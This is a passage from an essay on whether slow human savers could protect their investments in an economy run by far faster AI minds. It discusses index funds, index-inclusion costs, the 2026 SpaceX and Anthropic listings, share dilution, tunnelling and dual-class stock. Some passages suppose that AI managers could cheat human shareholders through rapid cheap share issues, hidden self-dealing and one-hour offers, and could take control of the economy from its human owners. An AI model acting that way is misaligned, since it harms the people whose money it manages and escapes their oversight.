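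All of these limits make it harder to use the money for good reasons. If the bookkeeper faced a $100,000 hospital bill, a limit of $2,000 a month would be a serious problem. She could arrange for the broker to pay hospitals directly, but criminals would then have a reason to pose as hospitals. A lock could also trap her in the wrong investment, such as bonds in an economy growing as fast as Hanson's. It would be better to restrict who can receive the money while letting the investments change.

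An opponent that couldn't get around the bookkeeper's limits might try to influence how she set them up, or persuade her that she no longer needed them. Mazzonna and Peracchi recommend that people commit to handing over financial decisions before they lose the ability to recognize that they should. The bookkeeper could likewise choose her limits most safely while her advisers still thought at her own speed.

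## Does owning the whole market avoid these losses?

One limit the bookkeeper could set in advance is to keep all her savings in index funds and sell a small slice each month to live on. She would then not have to pick shares or judge complicated products. Optimists have a strong argument, using only simple arithmetic, that this would protect her from even the cleverest traders.

### Sharpe's arithmetic

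In *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, Sharpe (1991) divided investors into two groups. Passive investors hold every asset in a market in proportion to its value, as an index fund does with the assets in its index. Everyone else is active, whatever their skill. Sharpe showed that, before costs, the average active dollar must earn the same return as the average passive dollar.

Suppose a market has two companies, A and B, each worth $300, and three investors with $200 each. The bookkeeper buys a third of each company. A faster mind works out that A will do well and buys only A, while another trader buys only B. Over the year, A rises by 50 percent and B falls by 10 percent.

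| Investor | Start | End | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | $100 of A, $100 of B | $240 | 20% |
| Faster mind | $200 of A | $300 | 50% |
| Other trader | $200 of B | $180 | −10% |
| Whole market | $600 | $720 | 20% |

The bookkeeper earned the market return. The two traders together also earned it, turning $400 into $480. The faster mind finished $60 ahead of the bookkeeper, and the other trader finished $60 behind her.

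A much cleverer mind couldn't have changed her result by trading, because she didn't trade. To get more of A halfway through the year, it would have had to buy from the other trader. If both traders had been faster minds, one would still have lost what the other won. The argument also holds if prices are wrong. If both companies were far too expensive, she would earn a poor return, but so would the traders as a group.

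After costs, she should do better than the average active investor, who pays more for research and trading. Some active investors can still beat the market, and professionals can beat it as a group if amateurs lose enough to them, as happened in Taiwan.

The arithmetic guarantees her the market return, but that return could be poor. If managers took money out of the companies they ran, all shareholders, including her, would earn less. Sharpe also noted in footnotes that he was ignoring new listings and assuming that passive investors buy before the period begins and sell after it ends. He acknowledged that when passive investors do trade, active investors may gain at their expense.

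### Why index holders have to trade

Pedersen (2018) argued in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* that those footnotes matter. People use "passive" both for an investor who owns the same fraction of everything and for one who never trades, but the two are the same only while the set of shares stays fixed. If company A sells new shares, or company C joins the market, the bookkeeper must buy some of them to keep owning a third of everything.

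Pedersen calculated that an investor who bought every listed American share and then did nothing would own only about 60 percent of the market ten years later. New shares usually bring new money into companies, so she would own a smaller fraction of a larger market and would not necessarily be poorer. But she would have missed the companies that listed after she bought.

Keeping up takes a moderate amount of trading. Between 1926 and 2015, new listings, share issues, buybacks and departures from the market came to an average of 5.3 percent of its value each year. The cost to an index holder is roughly the fraction of her holdings that she trades multiplied by how much worse her prices are than fair ones. If she trades 4 percent a year at prices 2 percent worse, she loses

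0.04 × 0.02 = 0.0008, or 0.08 percent a year.

On $400,000, that is $320. But if companies came and went a hundred times faster, she would have to trade 400 percent of her holdings a year, and the same 2 percent disadvantage would cost her 8 percent, or $32,000, which is more than she lives on.

A hundredfold increase is possible in Hanson's scenario, where the economy grows about 200 times as fast as today's. If her holdings grew with it, she would hardly notice an 8 percent loss beside a gain of 4,000 times. She would be much worse off if faster minds kept replacing one another's companies while the total value of the market stayed about the same. The 2 percent could also change, since it depends on how much more the other side knows.

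Her own withdrawals should cost very little. When she sells part of an index fund, she sells a little of every company in it, so a buyer has no reason to suspect that she knows something bad about one of them. Marco Sammon and John Shim, in research summarized by the investment firm Alpha Architect, found no clear loss when index funds bought or sold all their holdings in proportion. The funds lost money when they had to change which companies they held, or in what proportions.

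### What index changes cost

When the managers of an index announce that a company will join it, every fund that follows the index has to buy the shares, usually all on the same day. Other traders can buy first and sell to the funds at a higher price. *The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2022) measured how far share prices moved, relative to the market, from the day before such an announcement to the day after the company joined the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

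| Period | Companies joining | Companies leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | +3.4% | −4.6% |
| 1990s | +7.6% | −16.6% |
| 2000s | +5.2% | −12.3% |
| 2010–2020 | +0.8% | −0.6% |

The effect almost vanished even though index funds were buying a much larger fraction of each new member's shares, recently 7 or 8 percent. Greenwood and Sammon found a similar decline in other families of indexes. This is encouraging for the bookkeeper. Once traders knew that index funds would overpay on certain days, more of them prepared to sell on those days, and their competition reduced the profit. Faster minds would probably compete for that profit too.

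But part of the decline has a less reassuring explanation. More than 80 percent of companies joining the S&P 500 now move up from an index of medium-sized companies, compared with about 40 percent in the 1990s. Funds that follow the smaller index have to sell their shares when the S&P 500 funds have to buy them. Some of the price rise may also have moved to the weeks before the announcement, as traders got better at guessing which companies would join.

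Another study described by Alpha Architect avoided the first problem by leaving out companies that moved between related indexes. It covered ten American indexes from 2014 to 2023. On average, prices moved against index funds by more than 4 percent over the 20 trading days before a change, then reversed by 5.7 percent over the next month. So index changes still cost funds money when companies arrive from outside the related indexes.

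Index funds also lose because companies choose when to issue shares and when to buy them back. Managers tend to sell new shares when the price is high and buy shares back when it is low. An index fund has to take the other side, buying more of the companies that issue and selling some of those that buy back. In the 2026 version of their study, Sammon and Shim estimate that all these trades reduce an index's return by 0.46 to 0.69 percent a year. For the bookkeeper that would be $1,840 to $2,760, while a cheap index fund might charge her only $120 in fees. She wouldn't see the loss by comparing her fund with its index, because the index's return is calculated using the same prices.

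Some of this is profit she missed, not money that anyone took from her. Suppose a company worth $1,000 has ten shares, and she owns one. Each share is worth $100 but trades at $120. The company sells ten more shares at $120, which brings in $1,200, so it is now worth $2,200, or $110 a share. If she buys one of the new shares, her two shares are worth $220, which equals the $100 her old share was worth plus the $120 she paid, so she has lost nothing. If she buys none, her old share gains $10 at the expense of the buyers.

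A new listing is different because she doesn't already own shares that could gain from it. If her fund pays $120 for a share worth $100, the extra $20 goes to people who owned the company before she did.

### Very large new listings

New companies are the hardest for the public to value, since they have a short record and their founders know far more about them than anyone else. Index providers used to wait before adding them, which gave traders time to correct a bad price. In 2026 several providers shortened the wait for the largest new companies, as SpaceX, the rocket and AI company, and Anthropic, an AI developer, prepared to list. CME Group (2026), a futures exchange operator, compared the old and new rules.

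| Index | Earlier wait | Wait for the largest companies since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | Up to a year | 15 trading days |
| Russell 1000 | Usually until the next quarterly review | 5 trading days |
| S&P 500 | 12 months, with profits | Unchanged |

Nasdaq also dropped its requirement that at least 10 percent of a company's shares be available to the public. The index can now count up to three times as many shares as are available. About 4.3 percent of SpaceX's shares were due to be available to the public when it listed in June, so the index could count 12.9 percent. If index funds owned 5 percent of every company's counted shares, they would need 0.65 percent of SpaceX, which is 15 percent of the shares available to the public. Buying that much of a small supply in a short time could push up the price.

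SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, at a weight JPMorgan estimated at roughly 1.3 percent, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic will join on December 21. Funds are expected to buy roughly $6 billion of its shares, and products with over $800 billion in assets follow the index, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). In *AI: Feeding the Geese Again*, Parekh (2026) cites a higher JPMorgan estimate of more than $12 billion and compares the funds' investors to geese being fattened for foie gras.

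The possible loss is smaller than the comparison suggests. On these figures, the funds would put between 0.75 and 1.5 percent of their money into Anthropic. If the bookkeeper had all $400,000 in such a fund and the fund paid 10 percent too much for its Anthropic shares, she would lose about $300 to $550. A fund covering the whole American market would usually lose less, because a single new company would be a smaller part of it.

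Index funds may also have good reason to buy newly listed companies quickly. Vanguard's *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026) argues that early entry keeps an index representative of the market, and notes that one family of indexes has long admitted eligible companies within five trading days. A fund that waits a year avoids a bad opening price but also misses any growth in that year. Bloomberg's *SpaceX, Big IPOs Are Set to Gain Fast Entry to Nasdaq 100* (2026) reports that, according to Nasdaq, asset managers, including index fund managers, mostly supported its change to allow faster entry.

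Faster minds would make this choice harder. Fifteen trading days are about three weeks, which the typical em would experience as about 57 years, plenty of time to plan how to sell to the funds. But in an economy that doubled every month, companies could grow by 60 percent on average in those three weeks. An index that waited a year to add new companies would miss about 4,000-fold growth in the economy.

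The other danger is that someone could influence the rules. According to The Deep Dive's *Did Nasdaq Rewrite Its Index Rules for SpaceX?* (2026), Reuters reported in March that SpaceX's advisers had approached Nasdaq and other index providers about speeding up its entry. That doesn't prove they caused the change. But index investors let the provider choose their stocks, and a clever seller may find it easier to persuade a few index committees than millions of savers.

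### Growth that no index holds

The critic who compares human investors with the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution raises a more serious objection. The aristocrats could in principle have sold their land and bought into railways and steel mills, but he argues that nobody could in practice buy shares in everything, and that most of the growth went to new firms. Many of these began with a small loan and paid for their expansion out of profits, so outsiders could not invest. Someone who owns every established company in such an economy will fall behind as the new ones take over.

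Sharpe's arithmetic applies only within the market the investor has chosen, so it doesn't resolve this problem. The bookkeeper can earn the full return on listed shares while the economy grows much faster. Pedersen points out that nobody can be passive in private markets, because an investor can't demand to join every private deal on the same terms as everyone else. Some funds invest in private companies, but the critic expects a long chain of middlemen to take fees at every step.

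Even very broad funds don't match the whole market. In *Do Index Funds Incur Adverse Selection Costs?*, an episode of the podcast Rational Reminder, Sammon praised a Vanguard fund for following an index of more than 3,500 companies almost perfectly. The fund's returns still differ from those of the complete listed market, typically by about 0.7 percentage points a year in either direction. The listed market is also only part of all wealth. Sammon described how a private equity firm might buy a cheap company from public shareholders, keep it for five years, and list it again at a higher price. Index fund investors would sell low and buy back high, missing the gain in between.

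Missing a few companies can be expensive because a small number of companies produce most of the market's gains. The economist Hendrik Bessembinder reported in 2018 that the best-performing 4 percent of American listed companies since 1926 accounted for the stock market's entire net gain over short-term government debt. The other 96 percent together only matched the return on that debt.

Suppose an economy has 25 companies, each worth $4 billion. One grows a hundredfold and the others don't grow at all. The total rises from $100 billion to $496 billion, so an investor who put $100 into all 25 ends up with $496. An investor who could buy only the other 24 still has $100. Missing 4 percent of the economy at the start left her with about a fifth as much money. Bessembinder's finding is usually used to argue for index funds, because few people can pick the winners in advance, but it becomes an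 argument against them if index funds can't buy the winners.

Recent AI companies have grown very large before the public could buy their shares. SpaceX aimed for a value of at least $1.75 trillion when it listed. Before Anthropic's listing, Vanguard noted reports that it might be worth $1.0 to $1.5 trillion, less than six years after its founding. Amazon, by contrast, was worth less than half a billion dollars when it listed in 1997, so public shareholders could own it for almost all of its growth. Morningstar's *The SpaceX IPO* (2026) named OpenAI, Stripe and Databricks as other companies that might list at a higher value than any earlier American listing.

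Listing closes only part of the gap. Vanguard expected the public to be able to buy 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's shares at first, and most indexes count only those shares. An index might therefore weight a $1.2 trillion company as if it were worth about $72 billion. The bookkeeper would earn the same return as a founder on each dollar she had in Anthropic, but she would have far fewer dollars in it than if she held the true market portfolio.

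So far the cost to ordinary investors has been bearable. SpaceX and Anthropic together were worth perhaps $3 trillion at listing, about 2 percent of what American households own. Index fund investors also shared in some of Anthropic's earlier growth through Amazon and Alphabet, which had invested in it. If Anthropic's value rose from $1 trillion to $4 trillion, three-quarters of the $4 trillion would have been added after the public could buy shares.

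In an economy run by faster minds, the gap could be much wider. New companies might need so little human money that they would have no reason to list on a stock exchange. Some of the most valuable assets, such as the future earnings of minds that owned themselves, might not be for sale. The bookkeeper could then keep all her savings while the human share of wealth shrank.

### Who pays for accurate prices?

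The bookkeeper's index fund relies on other people's research to keep prices reasonable. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it. Prices would then stop reflecting new information. Prices must therefore be wrong often enough to reward the people who correct them.

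Pedersen describes what could happen if everybody held the index and nobody did research. Every investor would buy a fixed fraction of every new listing, so almost anyone could take a company public at almost any price. Many of these companies would fail, investors would flee, and even good companies would be unable to raise money.

Researchers now earn much of their money from people who trade on hunches. Suppose a market worth $100 trillion needs $100 billion of research a year, or 0.1 percent of its value. If hunch traders lose that much to the researchers, index holders get accurate prices almost for free. But if all the hunch traders take Sharpe's advice and buy index funds, the researchers can earn their money only from index holders, through the trades that index funds have to make. The bookkeeper's share of the $100 billion would be $400 a year.

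Index investing therefore becomes less rewarding as more people do it. In Pedersen's model, the index covers half of all securities, and passive investors own 40 percent of the shares in those companies. Active investors beat them by 0.49 percentage points a year before fees, and the gap widens as the passive group grows. If the index covers 80 percent of securities, the gap narrows to 0.22 points. Pedersen chose the inputs for illustration, but the results suggest that a broader index would protect passive investors better.

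Faster minds might do the research more cheaply, and competition could then reduce what they earned from it. In November, Shimao (2026) tested a version of this idea in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*. Every trader in the study's simulated markets had an imperfect private clue, and some also had AI that could find more patterns in public records. A private clue might be strong, unreported orders that an investor discovers by visiting a supplier, while the AI might find a pattern in documents that anyone can download.

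As strong AI spread, prices revealed less private information and more of what AI could infer from public records. Traders whose AI could already predict most of a company's results had less use for private clues, so they traded less on those clues. In one calculation, prices added about 13 percent less information to an advanced analysis of public records, but gave about 36 percent more information to an observer who could do only a simple analysis.

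The reward for having better AI also fell as more traders acquired it. In markets where neural networks did the trading, the reward dropped by 44 percent, because prices already reflected much of what a stronger system would have worked out. Shimao found a related pattern in American company data. Adding current market information, such as the share price, reduced a simple model's errors in predicting earnings by 0.60 percent, but a more advanced model's errors by only 0.14 percent.

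Both results are good news for the bookkeeper, who is a limited observer. Prices would include analysis that she could never do, and competition would hold down what she paid for it. But Shimao measured information and trading gains, not the costs of index funds, and the loss of private information could hurt the bookkeeper. If prices reveal less of what company insiders know, insiders will have a larger advantage when they decide to issue shares or list a company, which is when her fund has to buy.

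Index holders probably already pay more than they need to. Sammon and Shim tested indexes that followed the market closely but waited longer before responding to new listings, share issues and buybacks. Waiting saved about 0.5 percent a year, most of the cost they had measured. Fund managers rarely do this because their customers judge them by how closely they match the official index each day. Alpha Architect reports that in an earlier version of the study, a fund that adjusted once a year earned 0.25 percentage points more than one that adjusted every quarter, although it did slightly worse in one decade.

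These savings might shrink if every fund waited, because other investors would have to hold the new shares in the meantime and would want a lower price for doing so. In a much faster economy, waiting a year would also mean missing most of the growth. The bookkeeper would need a fund that waited long enough for rivals to expose a bad price but bought before the best companies had grown.

She also has to decide how much to keep in shares and how much in bonds, which an index doesn't determine. Many institutions sell shares on a regular schedule when their value has risen above a target, and other traders can predict these sales. *The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing* (Harvey, Mazzoleni and Melone, 2025) estimates that the practice costs investors about $16 billion a year, or $200 per American household. She could make her own adjustments on irregular dates, but she can't control the schedule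 of a pension fund that invests for her.

Even with these costs, index funds do well against today's alternatives. Pedersen, who works for a firm that sells active management, concludes that the average small investor would have done well to use cheap index funds. The top of Sammon and Shim's range for the hidden cost, 0.69 percent a year, is about half the 1.4 percent that European savers paid for structured products. An index of small companies can cost much more, though. Pedersen cites a study that put the loss on one such index, the Russell 2000, at about 1.3 percent a year and possibly as high as 1.84 percent, compared with at most 0.12 percent on the S&P 500.

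### Index holdings for people without savings

An index fund can't help someone who has nothing to put in it. Hanson has proposed selling workers cheap insurance that would pay them in index holdings if machines took most jobs. A custodian would set aside a mix of shares, bonds and real estate and divide its ownership into two tickets. The holder of one ticket would receive the assets if, for example, the fraction of people in the labor force fell from above 35 percent to below 10 percent within ten years, before a fixed date; otherwise, the holder of the other ticket would receive them.

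Suppose buyers think there is a 5 percent chance of such a collapse and expect the assets to be worth about the same either way. A $1,000 holding would then split into a $50 ticket for a worker and a $950 ticket for an investor willing to bet that jobs would last. The custodian already holds the assets, so the worker wouldn't depend on an insurer that might go bankrupt when millions of people claimed at once. Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1 percent yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. He thinks the main obstacle is regulation that may forbid selling such tickets to workers.

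Workers would have to buy the tickets before the price rose, and preferably before faster minds could predict the date much better than workers could. The tickets' exact wording would matter too. If the participation rate stopped at 11 percent, most people would have lost their jobs, but the tickets would pay nothing.

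## Can owners lose out while their company prospers?

An index fund can only pass on the market return. Managers can lower that return for every outside owner, even if the company is growing fast, by keeping part of its profit for themselves or by selling shares to their friends too cheaply.

### When new shares cost the old owners money

Suppose a company is worth $100 million and has a million shares, of which the bookkeeper owns 100, worth $10,000. The directors sell another 100,000 shares at the full price of $100 each. The company now has $10 million more in the bank, so it is worth $110 million, and each of its 1.1 million shares is still worth $100. The bookkeeper owns a smaller fraction of the company, but those 100 shares are still worth $10,000.

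If the directors sell the new shares at $80, they raise only $8 million. The company is then worth $108 million, or $98.18 a share, and the bookkeeper has lost $182. The buyers paid $80 for shares worth $98.18, and their total gain equals the old owners' total loss.

The same calculation works for any issue. Let the new shares be a fraction f of the old ones, and let d be the discount. For each dollar the company was worth before, it takes in f(1 − d) dollars, and it has 1 + f shares for every one it had. The old owners lose this fraction of their value:

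1 − (1 + f(1 − d))/(1 + f) = fd/(1 + f).

With f at 10 percent and d at 20 percent, the loss is 1.8 percent.

A single share issue, however large, can't cost the old owners more than the discount. Repeated issues can cost them more, because each discount is taken off a price that earlier ones have already lowered. The table shows the total loss when every issue is priced 20 percent too low.

| Issues in a year | Each adds 10% to the shares | Each adds 1% |
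|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 17% | 2% |
| 52 | 61% | 10% |
| 250 | 99% | 39% |

Speed matters because shareholders usually meet once a year, and the typical em would experience about 1,000 years between meetings. Human directors rarely sell new shares every week, since each sale takes negotiation and paperwork and gives someone time to object. Faster minds could arrange a sale every trading day. A sale that costs owners 0.2 percent might not seem worth a lawsuit, but a year of daily sales would take more than a third of the bookkeeper's money.

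A company's charter can slow this down. It often caps the number of shares directors may issue, and only a vote of the owners can raise the cap. If the cap allowed 10 percent more shares, the directors could make one large issue or about ten small ones before having to wait for the human owners to vote. But fast-growing companies tend to ask for a high cap, and owners who want the growth tend to agree.

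Outsiders can also gain when a company sells new shares too cheaply. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed in November, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the shares ended their first day at just over $97. If that price was right, the buyers got shares worth about $14 billion more than they paid. The new shares equalled roughly 6 percent of the existing ones, so the founders, employees and early backers lost a little under 1 percent of the value of their holdings to the buyers.

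Share awards to managers can reduce the value of other owners' shares. A manager with an option to buy at $50 when the share is worth $100 gets a 50 percent discount. If such options add 2 percent to the number of shares, the other owners lose about 1 percent. Companies did not always count this as a cost. Bernstein and Arnott (2003), in *Earnings Growth*, cite Wall Street estimates that stock options were worth 10 to 15 percent of large American companies' reported earnings around 2000, and that the accounts understated their effect.

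### The two percent dilution

Bernstein and Arnott's paper is mainly about a much larger figure, which people often misread as a loss. They compared the total value of American shares with an index of share prices. If total value rises tenfold while prices rise fivefold, the number of shares has in effect doubled. Between the end of 1925 and the end of 2001, total value grew 5.49 times as much as prices, or 2.3 percent more shares every year.

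They also compared dividends per share with national output in 16 countries during the twentieth century. The figures below are yearly averages after inflation. The United States is one of the seven countries in the second row.

| Countries | Growth of dividends per share | Growth of output | Gap | Total return on shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.6% | 3.3% | 2.7 points | 6.7% |
| Seven with little war damage | 0.7% | 3.0% | 2.3 points | 6.4% |
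| Nine with heavy war damage | −1.4% | 2.7% | 4.1 points | 4.0% |

The last column, which includes dividends, shows that the gap was mostly not a loss to shareholders. An American who reinvested every dividend would have seen her holding grow about twice as fast as the economy. Dividends per share lagged because more than half of economic growth came from new enterprises, which shareholders in the old companies neither funded nor owned.

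New shares cost existing owners money only when companies sell them for less than they are worth. If the number of shares grows by 2.3 percent a year and the average discount is 5 percent, the formula gives an annual loss of 0.11 percent, or $450 on the bookkeeper's $400,000. With a 20 percent discount, the loss would be 0.45 percent, or $1,800.

Later researchers corrected the comparison by counting buybacks. A company that spends $1 million on its own shares pays its owners as much as one that pays a $1 million dividend, but a study of dividends alone leaves out the buyback. CFA Institute's *In Practice Summary* (2017) notes that American companies had spent more on buybacks than on dividends in eight of the previous ten years. Straehl and Ibbotson's *The Long-Run Drivers of Stock Returns* (2017) added the two together for 1871 to 2014 and found that payouts per share grew about as fast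 as productivity, while total payouts from all companies kept up with the whole economy. Bernstein and Arnott had found that American dividends per share grew 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly than output per person, and buybacks probably explain much of that gap.

The number of shares grows in some countries and decades and shrinks in others. *Net Buybacks and the Seven Dwarfs* (L'Her, Masmoudi and Krishnamoorthy, 2018) found that over two decades companies issued more shares than they bought back in most national markets, but bought back more than they issued in several. MSCI's *Every Share Counts* (2025) reports persistent dilution in Qatar, Saudi Arabia and China between 2002 and 2025, while American companies bought back more than they issued. *The Impact of U.S. Stock Buybacks* (Haghani and White, 2025) reports that American buybacks were on course for a record $1.2 trillion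 in 2025, or 2 to 3 percent of the market's value.

The AI listings then increased the supply of shares. The News International's *Anthropic and SpaceX IPOs flood US stock market with new supply* (2026) cites Federal Reserve figures showing that shares issued minus shares bought back rose from $205.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $612.8 billion in the second. Analysts quoted in Reuters' *Giant AI stock listings undercut key source of support for US stocks* (2026) warn that such reversals have often come before a weak market. That is a reason to worry about prices, but a large issue at a fair price still takes no value from existing owners.

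The bookkeeper should worry more about the row for war-damaged countries. Their economies recovered, but new investors financed much of the rebuilding and came to own what they had financed. Bernstein and Arnott suggest that very fast technological change could have the same effect, because a factory that a rival has made obsolete is worth as little as one that has been bombed. Faster minds could make factories obsolete within weeks. The bookkeeper would lose her stake in the old factory even if nobody cheated her, and she would share in its replacement only if she had money to invest.

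### Taking money out through the side door

Managers can take a company's money without issuing shares by having the company make bad deals with another business they own. Economists call this tunnelling, a word that came from the Czech Republic in the 1990s, where insiders emptied companies as if through an underground tunnel.

*Tunneling*, a short 2000 paper by Simon Johnson, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer, describes the main methods. One is transfer pricing, in which the company trades with the insiders' business at unfair prices. For example, a company might make a part for $70 that sells for $100 on the open market. If it sells a million to its managers' own firm for $80 each, its profit falls from $30 million to $10 million, and the managers' firm makes the other $20 million.

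A cheap sale does the same thing in one step, as when a company sells its managers a $50 million patent for $20 million. In a squeeze-out, a majority owner uses its votes to force the remaining shareholders to sell to it, perhaps at $70 a share when the shares are worth $100. If the bookkeeper held 100 shares, she would lose $3,000. The company itself would lose nothing and might go on to have its best year.

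Johnson and his colleagues stress that much of this is legal, even in rich countries with honest courts. In one of their cases, the Peronnet family controlled a French company with other shareholders. Family members set up a second company that they alone owned, which borrowed money, built a warehouse and leased it to the first company. The rent repaid the loan. The other shareholders sued, arguing that their company could have built the warehouse itself. The court sided with the family. It accepted that the warehouse had served the first company's interests, and it did not look into whether the rent was fair.

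The researchers expected more cases like this under civil law, the tradition of France, Italy and Belgium, where judges rely more on statutes. British and American judges can apply a broad duty of loyalty to a scheme that no statute mentions. La Porta and others had already found, in the late 1990s, that countries with weaker protection for small shareholders had smaller stock markets and companies there raised less money from outsiders.

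In 2004, the economists Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales examined 393 sales of controlling stakes in 39 countries. They used the extra price that buyers paid for control to estimate what a controlling owner could get that other shareholders couldn't. The average was 14 percent of the value of the company's shares, but it ranged from −4 percent in Japan to 65 percent in Brazil. Control was worth less where the law protected small shareholders better, where newspapers had more readers, and where companies were more likely to pay their taxes. A tax inspector who looks for hidden profit does checking that small shareholders would otherwise have to do themselves.

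So the law can greatly reduce tunnelling, but all these protections rely on someone who can recognize a fair price. If a part is sold for $80, a judge can compare that with the $100 that strangers pay for it. If faster minds redesigned the part every week and sold it only to one another's companies, there might be no such price to compare. The managers could also give a plausible business reason for every deal, and even a quick lawsuit would leave them ample time to prepare one.

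### Who really runs the company?

Shareholders can in principle dismiss directors who cheat them. The critic who compares human investors with the landed aristocrats thinks this power is already weak and would become almost worthless under AI managers. Managers run the business every day and focus on one company, while an investor has money in thousands. Much of what happens inside a company depends on people and habits that outsiders never see. He concludes that owners can do little more than prevent the worst abuses. AI managers would also think faster than their owners, know more and cooperate better with one another, so humans could lose control of the economy long before they stopped owning it.

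The bookkeeper's own figures support him. If she spread $400,000 evenly over 3,500 companies, she would have about $114 in each. If one company's managers took 2 percent of its value, she would lose $2.29, which isn't worth an hour of her time. If managers at all 3,500 did the same, she would lose $8,000. Her fund can vote on behalf of millions of savers, but then she needs the fund's managers to be loyal and able to keep up with the companies' managers.

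Some companies now sell shares that carry almost no voting power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the five classes of stock in Anthropic's October filing. The public can buy only Class A, with one vote a share. A single Class F share, which the seven founders hold through a joint company, has 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything. It pays no share of the profits, and issuing new stock can't dilute it. Another single share lets a trust elect most of the board. According to the filing, Class A owners "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

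The founders' share disappears if the number of founders in the joint company stays below three for 90 days. Until then, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

SpaceX has a milder version. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has about 42 percent of the rights to its profits and more than 80 percent of the votes. That gap affects how tempting it is to tunnel. Someone who takes a dollar out of a company loses his own share of that dollar, so an owner with 42 percent comes out 58 cents ahead. Anthropic's founders own about a tenth of their company and have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2 percent. A controlling group with 2 percent would come out 98 cents ahead on each dollar it took. But people who are giving away most of their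 shares may have little interest in taking money from the company.

So far, weak voting rights haven't meant poor returns. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The figures show that outsiders can prosper without control when the people in charge want them to. They don't show that shareholders do better without power, because investors may accept two classes only from founders who already look exceptional. In 2025, 41 percent of all new American listings had more than one class, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades.

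### Contracts that protect owners

An owner who can't control the managers may still be able to limit how much they can harm her. The most direct defense against cheap share issues is a pre-emptive right, which lets existing owners buy new shares before anyone else, in proportion to what they hold. In the earlier example, the bookkeeper could buy 10 of the new shares for $800. She would then have 110 shares at $98.18, worth $10,800, which is her original $10,000 plus the $800 she paid. MSCI says more generally that owners who use these rights in full keep their fraction of the company and its earnings.

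But to use these rights in ten such issues in a year, she would have to add about $11,600 to her $10,000 holding, and she is trying to live on her savings. If the law lets her sell the rights instead, she can get her $182 back, as long as buyers compete for them. Pre-emptive rights also often don't cover share awards to employees or shares that a company uses to buy another business, and many American companies don't offer them at all.

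They don't protect her against tunnelling either. To guard against it, she might ask for a fixed dividend, since managers can invent profits in the accounts but need real cash to pay a dividend. But a fixed sum would soon be trivial in an economy that doubled every month. A fixed percentage of sales would grow with the company, and managers would find sales harder to hide than profit. In the transfer-pricing example, the unfair price reduced the company's profit by two-thirds but its sales by only a fifth, so an owner entitled to 5 percent of sales would have received $4 million instead of $5 million.

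Lending to the company gives an investor even stronger protection. A shareholder who suspects tunnelling has to prove that a deal was unfair, but a lender only has to show in court that a payment is late, and the company may then lose its assets. Managers could still take those assets before the loan is due, so a short loan is safer than a long one.

The drawback of lending is a lower return. From 1802 to 2001, by Bernstein and Arnott's figures, American shares returned 8.42 percent a year and bonds 4.88 percent. That gap of 3.54 percentage points would cost the bookkeeper about $14,000 a year, roughly twice what she would lose if every company she owned once issued 10 percent more shares at a 20 percent discount. In Hanson's economy, lenders would give up far more.

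### When a company no longer needs its owners' money

The usual answer to these fears is that founders pay for the cheating investors expect of them. If investors expect the founders of a new company to take a fifth of its future profits, they will pay a fifth less for its shares. To raise $80 million, the founders would have to sell shares that would be worth $100 million if investors trusted them. Someone who bought at the lower price would still earn a normal return, and would lose only if insiders took more than investors had expected.

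That restraint depends on how much money the company still needs to raise. Suppose insiders could take $10 billion once, and investors would then demand an extra 2 percent a year on any new money. If the company then raised $100 billion, the extra cost of $2 billion a year would use up the gain in five years. If it raised only $5 billion, the extra cost would be $100 million a year, which would take 100 years to use up the gain.

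Today's AI companies need a lot of capital. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before listing and still held $131 billion of it, but had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. The critic himself expects fast growth to make capital scarce and earn high returns. Investors should therefore have the most bargaining power while faster minds are still building data centers and power stations. Yet they are not using it to demand control. Anthropic sold a record amount of stock that gave buyers almost no control over the company, and the price rose on the first day.

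Investors who buy shares in a founder-controlled company may regret it later, because they could still hold those shares when the company no longer needs their money. Once its data centers are paid for, the company could finance its growth from its own profits. Many large American companies reached that stage long ago, and they still return about $1 trillion a year to shareholders through buybacks. Their managers have other reasons to do this: shareholders can vote them out, a rival can buy the company if its shares get too cheap, and much of their own pay is in shares. For a founder with a permanent majority of the votes, the only one of these reasons that applies is the founder's own stake in the shares.

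Companies might also still need capital but no longer need it from humans. If faster minds owned 98 percent of all wealth, a company that cheated only its human shareholders would scare off at most 2 percent of the capital it could raise. The faster investors might even approve if they shared in the gain. In that case, the bookkeeper's best protection would be to own the same kind of share as the faster investors, because managers could not dilute her stake without also diluting theirs, which those investors would notice.

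Holding the same shares as ems might not be enough to protect human investors. Managers could offer every shareholder the right to buy new stock at a 20 percent discount, on the same terms, but keep the offer open for only one hour. An em would experience that hour as six weeks. A human shareholder might sleep through it, and unless someone she trusted could respond for her in time, she would lose value to the shareholders who bought the new stock.

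## Can humans trust a faster mind to manage their money?

A human who sleeps through a one-hour share offer loses nothing if a manager as fast as the other buyers accepts it for her. That manager could also read her insurance policies, vote at company meetings and deal with persuasive callers. If humans could hire loyal managers as able as anyone else's, their slowness would hardly matter. Much therefore depends on whether such managers would exist and whether a slow owner could tell a loyal one from a thief.

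### The case for copying the winners

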